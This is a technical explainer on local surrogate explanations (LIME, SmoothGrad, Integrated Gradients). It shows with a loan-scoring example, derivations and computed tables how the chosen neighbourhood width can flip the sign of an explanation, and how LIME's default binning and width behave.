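# How the size of the neighbourhood changes a local explanation

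## What a local surrogate is, and why its range matters

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear one, that approximates a complicated model near a single input. Analysts use local surrogates to explain individual decisions of a black-box model, which people can query for outputs but whose workings they cannot see or cannot follow. The analyst runs the black box on many inputs similar to the original and fits the simple model to the resulting input-output pairs. The simple model then serves as the explanation of the original decision.

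The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME uses only the black box's outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network, a random forest or any other model.

Every local surrogate method requires the user to choose how far "the vicinity" extends, because the data have no natural boundary. Two defensible choices can give opposite explanations of the same decision. For example, a higher income can appear to help an applicant at one range but hurt the same applicant at another.

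### One loan decision

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £8,000 scores 52. She asks why the bank turned her down.

Giving her the model would not help, because a model can have too many weights for a person to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) predicted law students' first-year grades from three inputs with a small neural network, which still had 941 weights. Commercial models can be far larger.

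So an analyst builds a surrogate. The applicant's own application is the instance, the one input whose output needs explaining. The analyst makes up variants of it, with somewhat more income or somewhat less debt, and gets the bank's score for each. These variants, together with the weight that each receives in the fit, form the neighbourhood. The scale, or range, is how large that neighbourhood is. Suppose the fit comes out as

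$$\text{score} \approx 40 + 0.6 \times \text{income} - 0.75 \times \text{debt},$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. At an income of 30 and a debt of 8 this gives 52, which matches the bank's score. The numbers 0.6 and −0.75 are the coefficients. The sign of a coefficient shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score, and its size shows by how much per unit.

The applicant is 8 points short, and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.6 points according to the surrogate line, so she calculates that she needs about £13,300 more a year. This estimate is only as good as the line's fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate matches the black box over a stated neighbourhood. If the analyst's variants all had incomes between £28,000 and £32,000, the line may be excellent in that range but useless at £43,300, and she could not tell this from the equation's three numbers.

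### What LIME minimises

The general problem that Ribeiro and colleagues pose is to find

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the instance, and $G$ is the family of simple models the analyst will accept, such as linear models or decision trees. Each $g$ is one candidate from $G$. "Arg min" means the candidate that makes the sum in brackets smallest. This candidate, $\hat{g}$, is the explanation.

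$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants closer to the instance, so an error on a near-copy of the application counts more than an error on a remote one. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes the complexity of $g$. It can be the number of non-zero coefficients for a linear model, or the depth for a decision tree.

Minimising the error term alone would select the most complex model in the family, since extra detail can only improve the match, while minimising the penalty alone would select a model that uses no features. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to $K$ words by making the penalty infinite for any that use more. The textbook chapter *LIME* describes a similar approach as the usual practice, in which the software minimises only the error and the user decides beforehand how many features the explanation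 may have.

For their linear explanations Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the error term as a weighted sum of squares:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ is the simplified description of it that the surrogate takes as input (for a text, which words are present). $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the width, which sets how fast a variant's weight falls with distance from the instance.

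If income is the only feature and the neighbourhood is centred on the applicant's £30,000, a width of £5,000 gives a variant at £32,000 a weight of 0.85 and a variant at £40,000 a weight of 0.02. A width of £20,000 gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.78. The output of the bank's model at £40,000 therefore has almost no effect on the narrow fit and a large effect on the wide one. If the model treats people on £40,000 differently from people on £32,000, the two fits will have different coefficients.

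LIME's objective cannot select the width, because LIME minimises it over $g$ with $\pi_x$ already fixed. Minimising over the width as well would not help, because shrinking the neighbourhood can always reduce the error. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, every variant except the instance itself loses its weight, and the weighted error vanishes. If the black box $f$ is smooth, the fitted line then becomes the tangent, whose slope is the gradient of $f$ at that instance. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes the gradient as a model fitted to a domain of size zero. The gradient is well defined, but it can be very unstable and it predicts little. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the analyst picked a good width.

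Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to have local fidelity, meaning that it must correspond to "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being ...". This standard doesn't specify how large the vicinity is. They add that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the other way round. Two surrogates with different coefficients can therefore both be faithful, each to its own neighbourhood.

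### The same choice in other methods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), by Lakkaraju and co-authors, puts eight popular explanation methods, of which LIME is the best known, into one framework. All eight approximate the black box over some neighbourhood, and they differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

Two of the eight methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input, differ only in their neighbourhood, although practitioners know them as separate methods. In this framework, both fit a linear model by matching its slopes to the black box's gradients. Integrated Gradients does this along the entire straight line from an all-zero input to the instance, while Gradients × Input uses only the very end of that line, next to the instance. For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients would cover every application along the line from no income and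 no debt to her own, while Gradients × Input would cover only near-copies of hers.

The baseline value chosen for a feature can also affect a surrogate's range. LIME often works by switching features off and observing how the output changes. This is easy with a word in a document but not with a salary, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, because the bank's model only accepts applications with a valid salary. The analyst has to compare the applicant's salary with another salary as a baseline, and it is unclear which to use. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat this choice as an implicit restriction of the domain over which the surrogate is fitted, and note that it can substantially alter the importance of each feature.

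### One curve, several lines

Wachter and colleagues ask what kind of explanation would help a layperson about whom an automated system has made a decision, in the context of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They doubt that local surrogates are the answer. They write that it is unclear whether non-experts can interpret such models, or what use the models have beyond debugging by expert programmers. A figure in Appendix 1 supports this.

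The figure shows a score that depends on a single variable, $x$. Each panel has the same curve, the same point on it, and a straight line that approximates the curve around that point. The panels differ only in the range of the approximation, marked by black bars, and this changes the slope of the line. One line rises, so a higher $x$ appears to mean a higher score. Two are flat, so $x$ appears not to matter. Another falls, so a higher $x$ appears to mean a lower score.

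Wachter and colleagues then suppose that the person wants a lower score, −10 or below, and uses one of the lines to find the $x$ that would produce it.

| Basis for the answer | Where the score should reach −10 | What the curve does there |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line, an exact description of the curve around the point | $x = -2.5$ | The score is 91.5 |
| Two flat lines | Nowhere: the only possible score is 0 | – |
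| Falling line | $x$ near 0.9 | The curve is at a local maximum |
| The curve itself | $x = 2.15$ | The score reaches the target |

Someone who wanted to lower the score and trusted the rising line would decrease $x$ and miss the target by more than 100 points. If they trusted a flat line, they would give up. If they trusted the falling line, they would correctly increase $x$, but if they stopped where the line reaches −10, the actual score would be at a local peak.

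A defender of LIME could fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that the rising line describes the curve close to the point, with no promise that it would hold at −2.5. Using it there is extrapolation, and any tangent to a bending curve becomes inaccurate far enough from the point where it touches. Wachter and colleagues partly concede this. They call local lines and counterfactual explanations (statements of a changed input that would have produced a different output) "generally incomparable", and grant that a counterfactual does not help someone who wants to know the local slope.

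But the reply does not resolve the disagreement over the slope itself. The rising, flat and falling lines all describe the same point, so a person who only asks "does more $x$ raise my score or lower it?" gets three different answers, even without extrapolating. The reply also holds only if the recipient, the person given the explanation, knows where the line stops being valid. The black bars show this in the figure, but a list of coefficients has no such marks.

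The figure proves that changing the range can reverse an explanation, even with one variable and no random noise, but it cannot show how often this happens with the models that banks use. Its curve changes sharply, from 91.5 to −10 in less than five units of $x$, with a bump on the way. If income were the only feature and the score always rose with it, every fitted line would slope upwards, whatever the range. An explanation can reverse only if the black box's output both rises and falls within the ranges being compared.

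The textbook chapter *LIME* gives another one-feature example, in which three different widths produce three different surrogates for the prediction at $x = 1.6$. The chapter leaves open whether the "true" local effect there should be negative, positive or zero.

### Which way is north?

Wachter and colleagues think the ideal scale depends on what the recipient will use the explanation for, so they do not single out one of their lines as correct. They illustrate this with a driver who asks a passer-by which way to go for north. If the driver is not going far, pointing north is enough. On a longer trip it may not be, because a road that sets off northwards can double back or end in a cul-de-sac. For a very long journey, the driver may do better to head for the inter-city road network, whatever direction it lies in.

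The passer-by can ask how far the driver is going, but an automated explanation method usually has no such step. Wachter and colleagues describe the explanations as generic, meant to be useful to the recipient however they use them, so the method sets a range without information about the intended use. Choosing that range is difficult because of what they describe as a three-way trade-off between how accurate the approximation is, how easy it is to understand, and how large a domain it is valid for.

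The loan applicant could have the same needs as any of these drivers. If she can pay off £500 of debt this month and wants to know whether that would bring her nearer to 60, she needs the slope at her own application. If she has been offered a job at £45,000, that slope may mislead her badly, and she needs to know how the bank's model behaves at an income 50% higher than hers. A line that answers one of these questions well can be wrong for the other, and its slope can even have the wrong sign. Wachter and colleagues say only that deciding which approximation would most help a layperson is "non-trivial".

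## Why the slope changes with the range of inputs

Fitting a straight line to a curve reduces the curve's many slopes to a single number, the line's coefficient. If the weights follow a bell curve around the instance, this coefficient is exactly the weighted average of the curve's slopes. A wider neighbourhood includes slopes from further away, and if enough of them have the opposite sign, the coefficient changes sign.

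### The coefficient as an average gradient

Suppose a black box $f$ has a single feature $x$, and the instance being explained is at $x_0$. Let the weights follow a Gaussian curve centred on $x_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose the analyst has so many variants that sampling error disappears. A variant at distance $D$ from $x_0$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. LIME's published formula omits the 2, so $\sigma = 1$ here corresponds to a width of about 1.41 in LIME.

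Write $X$ for a random input drawn from this normal distribution. Least squares picks the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise the average squared error:

$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - a - b(X - x_0))^2\bigr].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives the textbook regression slope,

$$b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X, f(X))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The next step uses a property of the normal density $\varphi$, whose derivative is $\varphi'(x) = -\frac{x - x_0}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(x)$. Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

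$$\operatorname{cov}(X, f(X)) = \int (x - x_0)\, f(x)\, \varphi(x)\, dx = -\sigma^2 \int f(x)\, \varphi'(x)\, dx = \sigma^2 \int f'(x)\, \varphi(x)\, dx.$$

This identity is known as Stein's lemma. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves

$$b = \mathbb{E}[f'(X)].$$

The coefficient is the average gradient of the black box $f$ over the neighbourhood, provided that $f$ has no jumps and does not grow too fast in the tails. For the loan applicant, the income coefficient is how steeply the score rises with income, averaged over all the variants. Her own application has the largest weight in that average, but the slope there may be far from the average.

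### A curve whose slope reverses

Let $f(x) = x - 2\sin x$ and $x_0 = 0$, where $x$ is the change in some feature from the applicant's present value and $f(x)$ is the resulting change in her score. The curve falls between $x = -1.05$ and $x = 1.05$ and rises on either side. An increase of less than 1.90 in the feature lowers her score, and a larger one raises it.

The gradient is $f'(x) = 1 - 2\cos x$. The average of $\cos X$ under the normal curve is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, so the slope of the surrogate is

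$$b(\sigma) = 1 - 2e^{-\sigma^2/2}.$$

The table gives this slope at several ranges and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's output that the line accounts for. All figures for this example are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

| $\sigma$ | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
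| 2 | +0.73 | 0.55 |
| 3 | +0.98 | 0.81 |
| 5 | +1.00 | 0.93 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 96% of the weight lies on the falling stretch in the middle, so the average slope is negative. At $\sigma = 1.18$, the falling stretch still holds about 63% of the weight, but the average slope is zero. This is because the curve never falls by more than 1 unit per unit of $x$, while further out it climbs by as much as 3, so the rises cancel the falls despite having less weight. At larger $\sigma$, the rises outweigh the falls and the average slope is positive.

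### Opposite slopes with equally good fits

An analyst who picked $\sigma = 0.5$ would report that increasing $x$ lowers the score, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, while a colleague who picked $\sigma = 5$ would report that increasing $x$ raises it, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Each line fits the model well in its own neighbourhood, so $R^2$ gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied paper on energy systems, measures the local $R^2$ of each LIME surrogate and takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. This is true of the neighbourhood on which the $R^2$ was measured, but a high $R^2$ is not evidence about any other neighbourhood, or about whether this one suits the question. The paper also checks stability by repeating each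 explanation 10 times with different random seeds. This detects sampling noise but would miss the problem in the table, because with enough variants, all ten repetitions at $\sigma = 0.5$ would give a slope near −0.76.

The two analysts' lines differ in average squared error only because the error shrinks with the range. It is about 0.008 for the narrow line, at $\sigma = 0.5$, and about 2 for the wide line, at $\sigma = 5$, which is nearly 250 times as large. $R^2$ corrects for this by comparing the error with the total variation, which grows from 0.15 to 27 between the two ranges. The wide line has a high $R^2$ because it captures the long upward trend, although its direction is wrong around the instance.

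The fit does give one useful warning. For a line with one feature,

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)},$$

so $R^2$ must be zero wherever the slope is zero. If the slope changes sign smoothly as the range grows, the fit has to collapse on the way and then recover. An analyst who plots $R^2$ against $\sigma$ will see the dip. An analyst who fits at a single $\sigma$ will not, unless that $\sigma$ happens to be close to the reversal.

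A line can also be flat because rises and falls in the function cancel out. If $f(x) = x^2$ and the instance is at 0, the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right, so the slope is zero at every range even though the score depends only on $x$. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, point out that, in general, averaging gradients symmetrically around an instance captures only the "odd" part of the function, the part that changes sign when reflected through the instance. They consider this a defect because an attribution should reflect a feature's total contribution.

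### The shape of the window

Gaussian weights make the algebra simple, but an analyst could just as well give equal weight to every variant between $-h$ and $h$ and ignore the rest. For the same curve the least-squares slope is then

$$b(h) = 1 - \frac{6(\sin h - h\cos h)}{h^3},$$

which changes sign at an $h$ of about 2.5. A flat window of that size has a standard deviation of 1.44, noticeably more than the 1.18 at which the Gaussian slope reverses. If the two windows have the same standard deviation of 1.18, the Gaussian line is level while the flat window's line slopes down at −0.28. Stating a standard deviation is therefore not quite enough to pin down the explanation.

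When the fit weights all inputs equally, its slope is still an average of gradients, but not an equally weighted one. Integrating by parts again shows that the gradient at $x$ has a weight proportional to $h^2 - x^2$, so gradients near the edge of the window hardly matter. An unweighted average of the gradients between $-h$ and $h$ changes sign at $h = 1.90$. For any $h$ between 1.90 and 2.5, that average is positive, but the best-fitting line over the same inputs slopes down. The slope of the fit and the average gradient under the same weights always agree only when those weights are Gaussian.

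### Shrinking the range to zero

The instability that Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of can be severe when we try to avoid choosing a neighbourhood size by reducing $\sigma$ to zero, which leaves the plain gradient (−1 in the example). A small change to the example shows this.

Adding a ripple of $0.002\sin(1000x)$ to the curve changes no output by more than 0.002, which nobody would notice in a loan score. The ripple's gradient at zero is $0.002 \times 1000 = 2$, so the curve's gradient there changes from −1 to +1. A line fitted with $\sigma = 0.1$ still has a slope of −0.99, because the ripple's ups and downs cancel within the window.

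The slope can also change over very short distances in real networks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) took an image that a classifier labelled correctly and moved it a tiny distance towards a slightly noisier copy. A person could not tell the two ends of the path apart, and the classifier gave the right label throughout, but the gradients for a single pixel changed substantially. Smilkov and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect smooth gradients. Many networks are also built from units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, which puts kinks in the function.

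Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, formally analyse how much a recipient can learn from a gradient alone. They start with the set of functions that the black box might be, given its output at the instance. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. If the recipient knows only that the black box is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the remaining candidates can still do almost anything a tiny distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the function is known to have low gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region.

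A line fitted over a nonzero range is different from a gradient at one point, so this proof does not apply to every local surrogate. It does show why shrinking the range to zero is not a neutral default, since that is the scale at which the recipient of an explanation most needs outside assurance about the black box.

### SmoothGrad and its link to LIME

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy for unstable gradients was to average them. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy, and reports the mean:

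$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad estimates the average gradient derived above from $n$ samples, and its noise level $\sigma$ sets the range of inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* therefore treats the plain gradient as the limit of SmoothGrad as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

Smilkov and colleagues had to set $\sigma$ by eye. On photographs, noise of 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values seemed to give the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image. They acknowledged that the ideal level varied from image to image, and that they had no ground truth to check against. Judging a map by whether it looks sensible to a person is a weak test, because the network may not rely on the pixels a person would. The test also doesn't help with a loan application,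 which has no picture to inspect.

SmoothGrad and LIME look like very different procedures. SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, while LIME needs only its outputs and fits a regression to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME, which they call C-LIME, give the same explanation once the number of samples is large. C-LIME draws its variants from a normal distribution centred on the instance and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no distance weights and no penalty for complexity. Both methods then return

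$$\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the variants, which records how far each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature this reduces to the slope formula at the start of the section. The proof for SmoothGrad uses the several-variable version of Stein's lemma.

They checked the result on small neural networks trained on three datasets, including one on the bankruptcy of Polish companies. The two methods' explanations were close with as few as 100 variants, far fewer than the theory required. On the bankruptcy data, they repeated the test at variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the methods converged faster at the smaller values. These tests compare the two methods at the same $\sigma$, so they give no reason to expect either method's explanation to stay the same when $\sigma$ changes,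 and the formula implies that it often won't.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that explanations become steadier as $\sigma$ grows, in the sense that two nearly identical applicants cannot receive very different ones. In the running example, the slope at $\sigma = 0.5$ varies between −0.76 and +2.76 depending on where along the curve the instance lies. At $\sigma = 3$ it stays between 0.98 and 1.02 everywhere, so even dissimilar applicants receive nearly the same explanation, which hardly reflects the individual case.

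The equivalence can fail for credit models built from decision trees, because their outputs jump. Agarwal and colleagues' statement of Stein's lemma requires only that the gradient exist almost everywhere. A step function meets that condition, but the identity does not hold for functions with jumps. Suppose the bank adds 10 points once income reaches £35,000 and otherwise ignores income, and the applicant earns £30,000. The gradient is zero at every income except the threshold, where it is undefined, so SmoothGrad gives income no effect. A fitted line has a slope equal to the height of the jump times the normal density at the threshold. That slope is practically zero at a standard deviation $\sigma$ of £1,000, 0.48 points per £1,000 at £5,000, and 0.19 at £20,000. It is largest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the threshold, so its size depends on the analyst's choice of $\sigma$ as well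 as on the bank's rule.

The standard LIME software is further from the gradient than C-LIME because it sorts each numerical feature into bins before fitting. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Explaining the Explainer* that this binning removes the obvious link with the gradient. They still found a link for linear black boxes, where LIME's coefficients are proportional to the black box's own.

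### Range as a filter

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe these effects in terms of signal processing, treating the black box as a sum of waves of different lengths. Taking a gradient magnifies short waves, such as the ripple, whose height was only 0.002 but whose slope was 2. Averaging over noise suppresses short waves, and more noise suppresses them further. Together, the two operations form a band-pass filter, which lets through waves of medium length and blocks the rest.

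For the Gaussian average, a wave of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per unit of $x$) contributes to the slope in proportion to

$$\omega\, e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Among waves of equal height, those about 6.3 times as long as $\sigma$ contribute most to the fitted slope. A narrow fit and a wide fit therefore respond to different components of the same black box, and those components may slope in different directions.

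Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the sign of an integrated gradient (computed without the usual multiplication by the input) depends on the perturbation level, and that the attribution is exactly zero at some level. They conclude that a negative sign does not necessarily mean that a feature counted against the prediction.

They prefer to square the gradients before averaging, so that rises and falls cannot cancel. In the running example, the average squared gradient at $\sigma = 1.18$ is about 1.13, even though the ordinary average is zero. The squared average correctly shows that the feature matters. But squaring removes the sign, which an applicant needs in order to decide whether to raise or lower something. It also doesn't remove the dependence on range, because Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that explanations based on squared gradients can also be contradictory when $\sigma$ changes.

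### Several features at once

With more than one feature, a coefficient can depend on the range of inputs even if the black box responds to that feature in a straight line. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee, and will accept that it is a spider only on learning that it has both eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate must give legs and wings one weight each, and no pair of weights can describe a belief that depends on the combination.

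Interactions of this kind can reverse a sign. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(x_2^2 - 1)$ with the instance at zero. For any fixed $x_2$, the output is a straight line in $x_1$, with slope $x_2^2 - 1$. If $x_2$ varies with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, the average of $x_2^2$ is $\sigma_2^2$, so the coefficient of $x_1$ is

$$\sigma_2^2 - 1.$$

The slope for $x_1$ is negative when $\sigma_2$ is below 1 and positive when it is above 1, however far $x_1$ ranges. An analyst could therefore reverse the reported effect of income by widening the window only for debt. The quality of the fit is a clearer warning sign here than it was with one feature. If both features have the same range and vary independently, the line accounts for nearly all the variation when the range is small, but never for more than a third of it once the sign has changed. This doesn't happen with a simple product, $x_1x_2$, because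 the average gradient for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$ at the centre of the window, and widening a symmetric window doesn't change it.

Agarwal and colleagues' formula holds for any invertible covariance matrix. So even when features are correlated, the regression recovers the true coefficients of a linear black box at every range of inputs, provided the surrogate includes every feature. If the surrogate leaves a feature out, correlation can distort the coefficients.

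Suppose the bank's score rises by 1 for each unit of income and falls by 2 for each unit of debt, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Income and debt have a correlation of 0.8, because people who earn more also borrow more. An applicant who is average on both asks only about income, so the analyst fits a line to income alone, using real past applicants weighted by their closeness to her. At a very small range, most of the weight falls on people who resemble her in both income and debt, and among them the two are almost uncorrelated. The income coefficient at $\sigma = 0.1$ is +0.96, close to the true value. As the range grows, income and debt become more correlated in the weighted data, so the income coefficient includes more of the effect of debt. It reaches zero at a $\sigma$ of about 0.77 and is −0.54 at $\sigma = 3$.

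The bank's model in this example is a linear formula in which higher income always helps the applicant, so the reversal comes entirely from the neighbourhood. The reversal would disappear if the analyst made up variants in which income and debt varied independently. But some of those variants would describe very unusual applicants, with high incomes and no debt or low incomes and a lot of debt.

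## How LIME builds its neighbourhood

LIME's standard software for tabular data (rows of cases, columns of features) generates variants by varying each feature independently, so it produces the unusual applicants just described regardless of the correlations in the real data. The width only changes how much each variant counts in the fit, so a smaller width does not bring any variant closer to the instance.

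### The default algorithm

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. Suppose the bank's model uses ten features and the analyst gives LIME a table of past applications.

1. LIME cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the past applicants.
2. To make a variant, it picks one bin at random for each feature.
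3. It draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution, using the mean and standard deviation of the past applicants in the bin.
4. It records a 1 for each feature whose bin is the same as the applicant's, and a 0 for each of the others.
5. It gets the black box's score for the variant and gives the variant a weight.
6. After 5,000 variants, it fits a linear model that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros. A ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients, pulls them towards zero.

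The weight of a variant is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the width and $D^2$ is the number of features on which the variant's bin differs from the applicant's. The distance takes no account of pounds. If one bin runs from £20,000 to £32,000, variants at £20,100 and £31,900 both count as matching an applicant who earns £30,000, while a variant at £32,100 does not.

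Steps 2 to 6 use only the applicant's bins, so LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two applicants who fall into the same bin on every feature. If a bin boundary separates two applicants, their explanations can be very different even when their applications are nearly identical.

### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and von Luxburg derive an exact formula for the coefficients when the number of variants is large and there is no penalty. It simplifies to

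$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid \text{same bin on feature } j] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid \text{different bin on feature } j],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over variants, using their weights. The coefficient compares the people in the applicant's bin with everyone outside it, so it is not a slope.

For example, suppose the score rises by 0.6 for every £1,000 of income, and the variants in the four income bins earn £14,000, £26,000, £38,000 and £62,000 on average. The applicant on £30,000 is in the second bin. The other three bins average £38,000, so her income coefficient is 0.6 × (26 − 38) = −7.2. Someone on £33,000 is in the third bin, so their coefficient is 0.6 × (38 − 34) = +2.4. An extra £1,000 would raise either applicant's score by the same 0.6. The −7.2 means that variants in her bin score lower on average than variants outside it, but a reader could take it to mean that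 income counts against her.

When the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are the black box's own coefficients multiplied by a factor that depends only on the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that this factor can be zero. They trained LIME's bins on data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and explained a linear model with ten features. With four bins per feature, the coefficients were clearly nonzero. With five, the instance was in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the others, and all ten coefficients were near zero.

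The width does not appear in that factor, so changing it does not affect the explanation of a linear model. The same is true of any additive model, one that sums a separate curve for each feature, because every variant outside the applicant's bin on a feature loses the same proportion of its weight. The bins set the range for these models, so default LIME would give the same explanation of the curve $x - 2\sin x$ at every width, even though the slope of a line fitted directly to that curve changes sign as the width changes.

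The width matters when features interact. Suppose the model has only two features, income and debt. Being in the applicant's income bin adds 3 points for people who share her debt bin and subtracts 2 points for people who don't. The income coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects, and the width determines the weights. At a width of 0.5, variants that share her debt bin carry about 71% of the total weight, and the coefficient is +1.6. At the default width for two features, 1.06, they carry 34%, and the coefficient is −0.3.

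Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a model trained on wine data, the coefficient of one feature changed sign as they varied the width, which they call worrying.

### The default width

Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's source file, sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features:

$$\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}.$$

LIME's documentation gives the same rule, but research papers often print a different one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, *Explaining the Explainer*, by the same authors, gives $0.75d$, and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75 regardless of the number of features. For ten features, the code gives a width of 2.37, while the three printed versions give 2.74, 7.5 and 0.75. Anyone reproducing a published result with "the default width" should check which number the experiment used.

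With the width from the code, a variant that matches the applicant on no feature at all has $D^2 = d$ and a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2 \times 0.5625\,d}\right) = \exp(-0.889) \approx 0.41.$$

Under the default, an applicant who differs from the instance in every feature counts for 41% as much as a perfect match. This is the lowest weight any variant can have, and it is the same for any number of features because that number cancels.

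In practice the weights have even less effect than this suggests, because perfect matches are rare. A variant has a one-in-four chance of matching on each feature, so with ten features it matches on 2.5 of them on average. The default weights raise that average only to 2.7, and with twenty features they raise it from 5 to 5.2. The default explanation of a model with many features is therefore close to an unweighted comparison over the whole range of the training data.

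The default width varies between libraries. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, sets it to 25 for tabular data. With ten binned features, a variant that matches the original in none of them still has a weight of 0.99, so the weighting has almost no effect.

### Why a smaller width leaves nothing to fit

Reducing the width to get a more local explanation shrinks the weights of variants that don't match all the applicant's bins towards zero, but adds no closer variants. With ten features, only about one variant in a million ($4^{10}$ is 1,048,576) falls into the applicant's bin on every feature, so a run of 5,000 variants has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one.

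The table gives the effect for ten features and 5,000 variants, calculated from the weight formula.

| Width | Weight of a variant that matches nowhere | Weighted share of variants matching on a given feature | Expected total weight of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.41 | 27% | 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 35% | 151 |
| 0.7 | 0.00004 | 48% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.000000002 | 71% | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | practically 0 | 99.9% | 0.005 |

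The software also includes the instance itself as a data point, always with a weight of 1. At a width of 0.5, that single point outweighs all 5,000 variants together. One point cannot determine ten coefficients, and the ridge penalty, whose constant is also 1, shrinks them almost to zero.

When the width is small, the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero because the variants have too little weight to offset it. Garreau and von Luxburg write that every coefficient tends to zero as the width does, and their plots for the wine model show this. The small width cannot be the whole cause, because their formula for linear models, which leaves out the penalty, gives the same coefficients at every width. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) reach the same conclusion for images in *GLIME*.

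Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's output will be close to their formula if there are enough variants, but for ten features and four bins the proof requires more than $10^{16}$. In their experiments, though, the measured coefficients matched the predictions for linear models of 10 and 20 features, using 5,000 variants and the default width they assumed. They warn that convergence is poor at widths below about 1.

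They recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory. A large width avoids the collapse, but they also point out that a sufficiently large one is redundant, because it amounts to giving every variant a weight of 1. An analyst who follows the advice gets stable coefficients but loses most of the control over range that the width was supposed to provide.

### Neighbourhoods that drift towards the average

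If users switch the bins off, LIME fits its line to the actual feature values and measures distance in standard deviations, which seems closer to the idea of a neighbourhood around the applicant. But by default it still draws the variants around the average of the training data. The Hugging Face copy of the code has an option to draw them around the applicant instead, which works only when the bins are off.

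Garreau and von Luxburg worked out where the weighted variants end up in *Explaining the Explainer*, which studies a simplified LIME with normally distributed variants and weights based on true distance. If the variants have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the instance is at $\xi$, the weighted variants again follow a normal distribution, with

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\nu^2\mu + \sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

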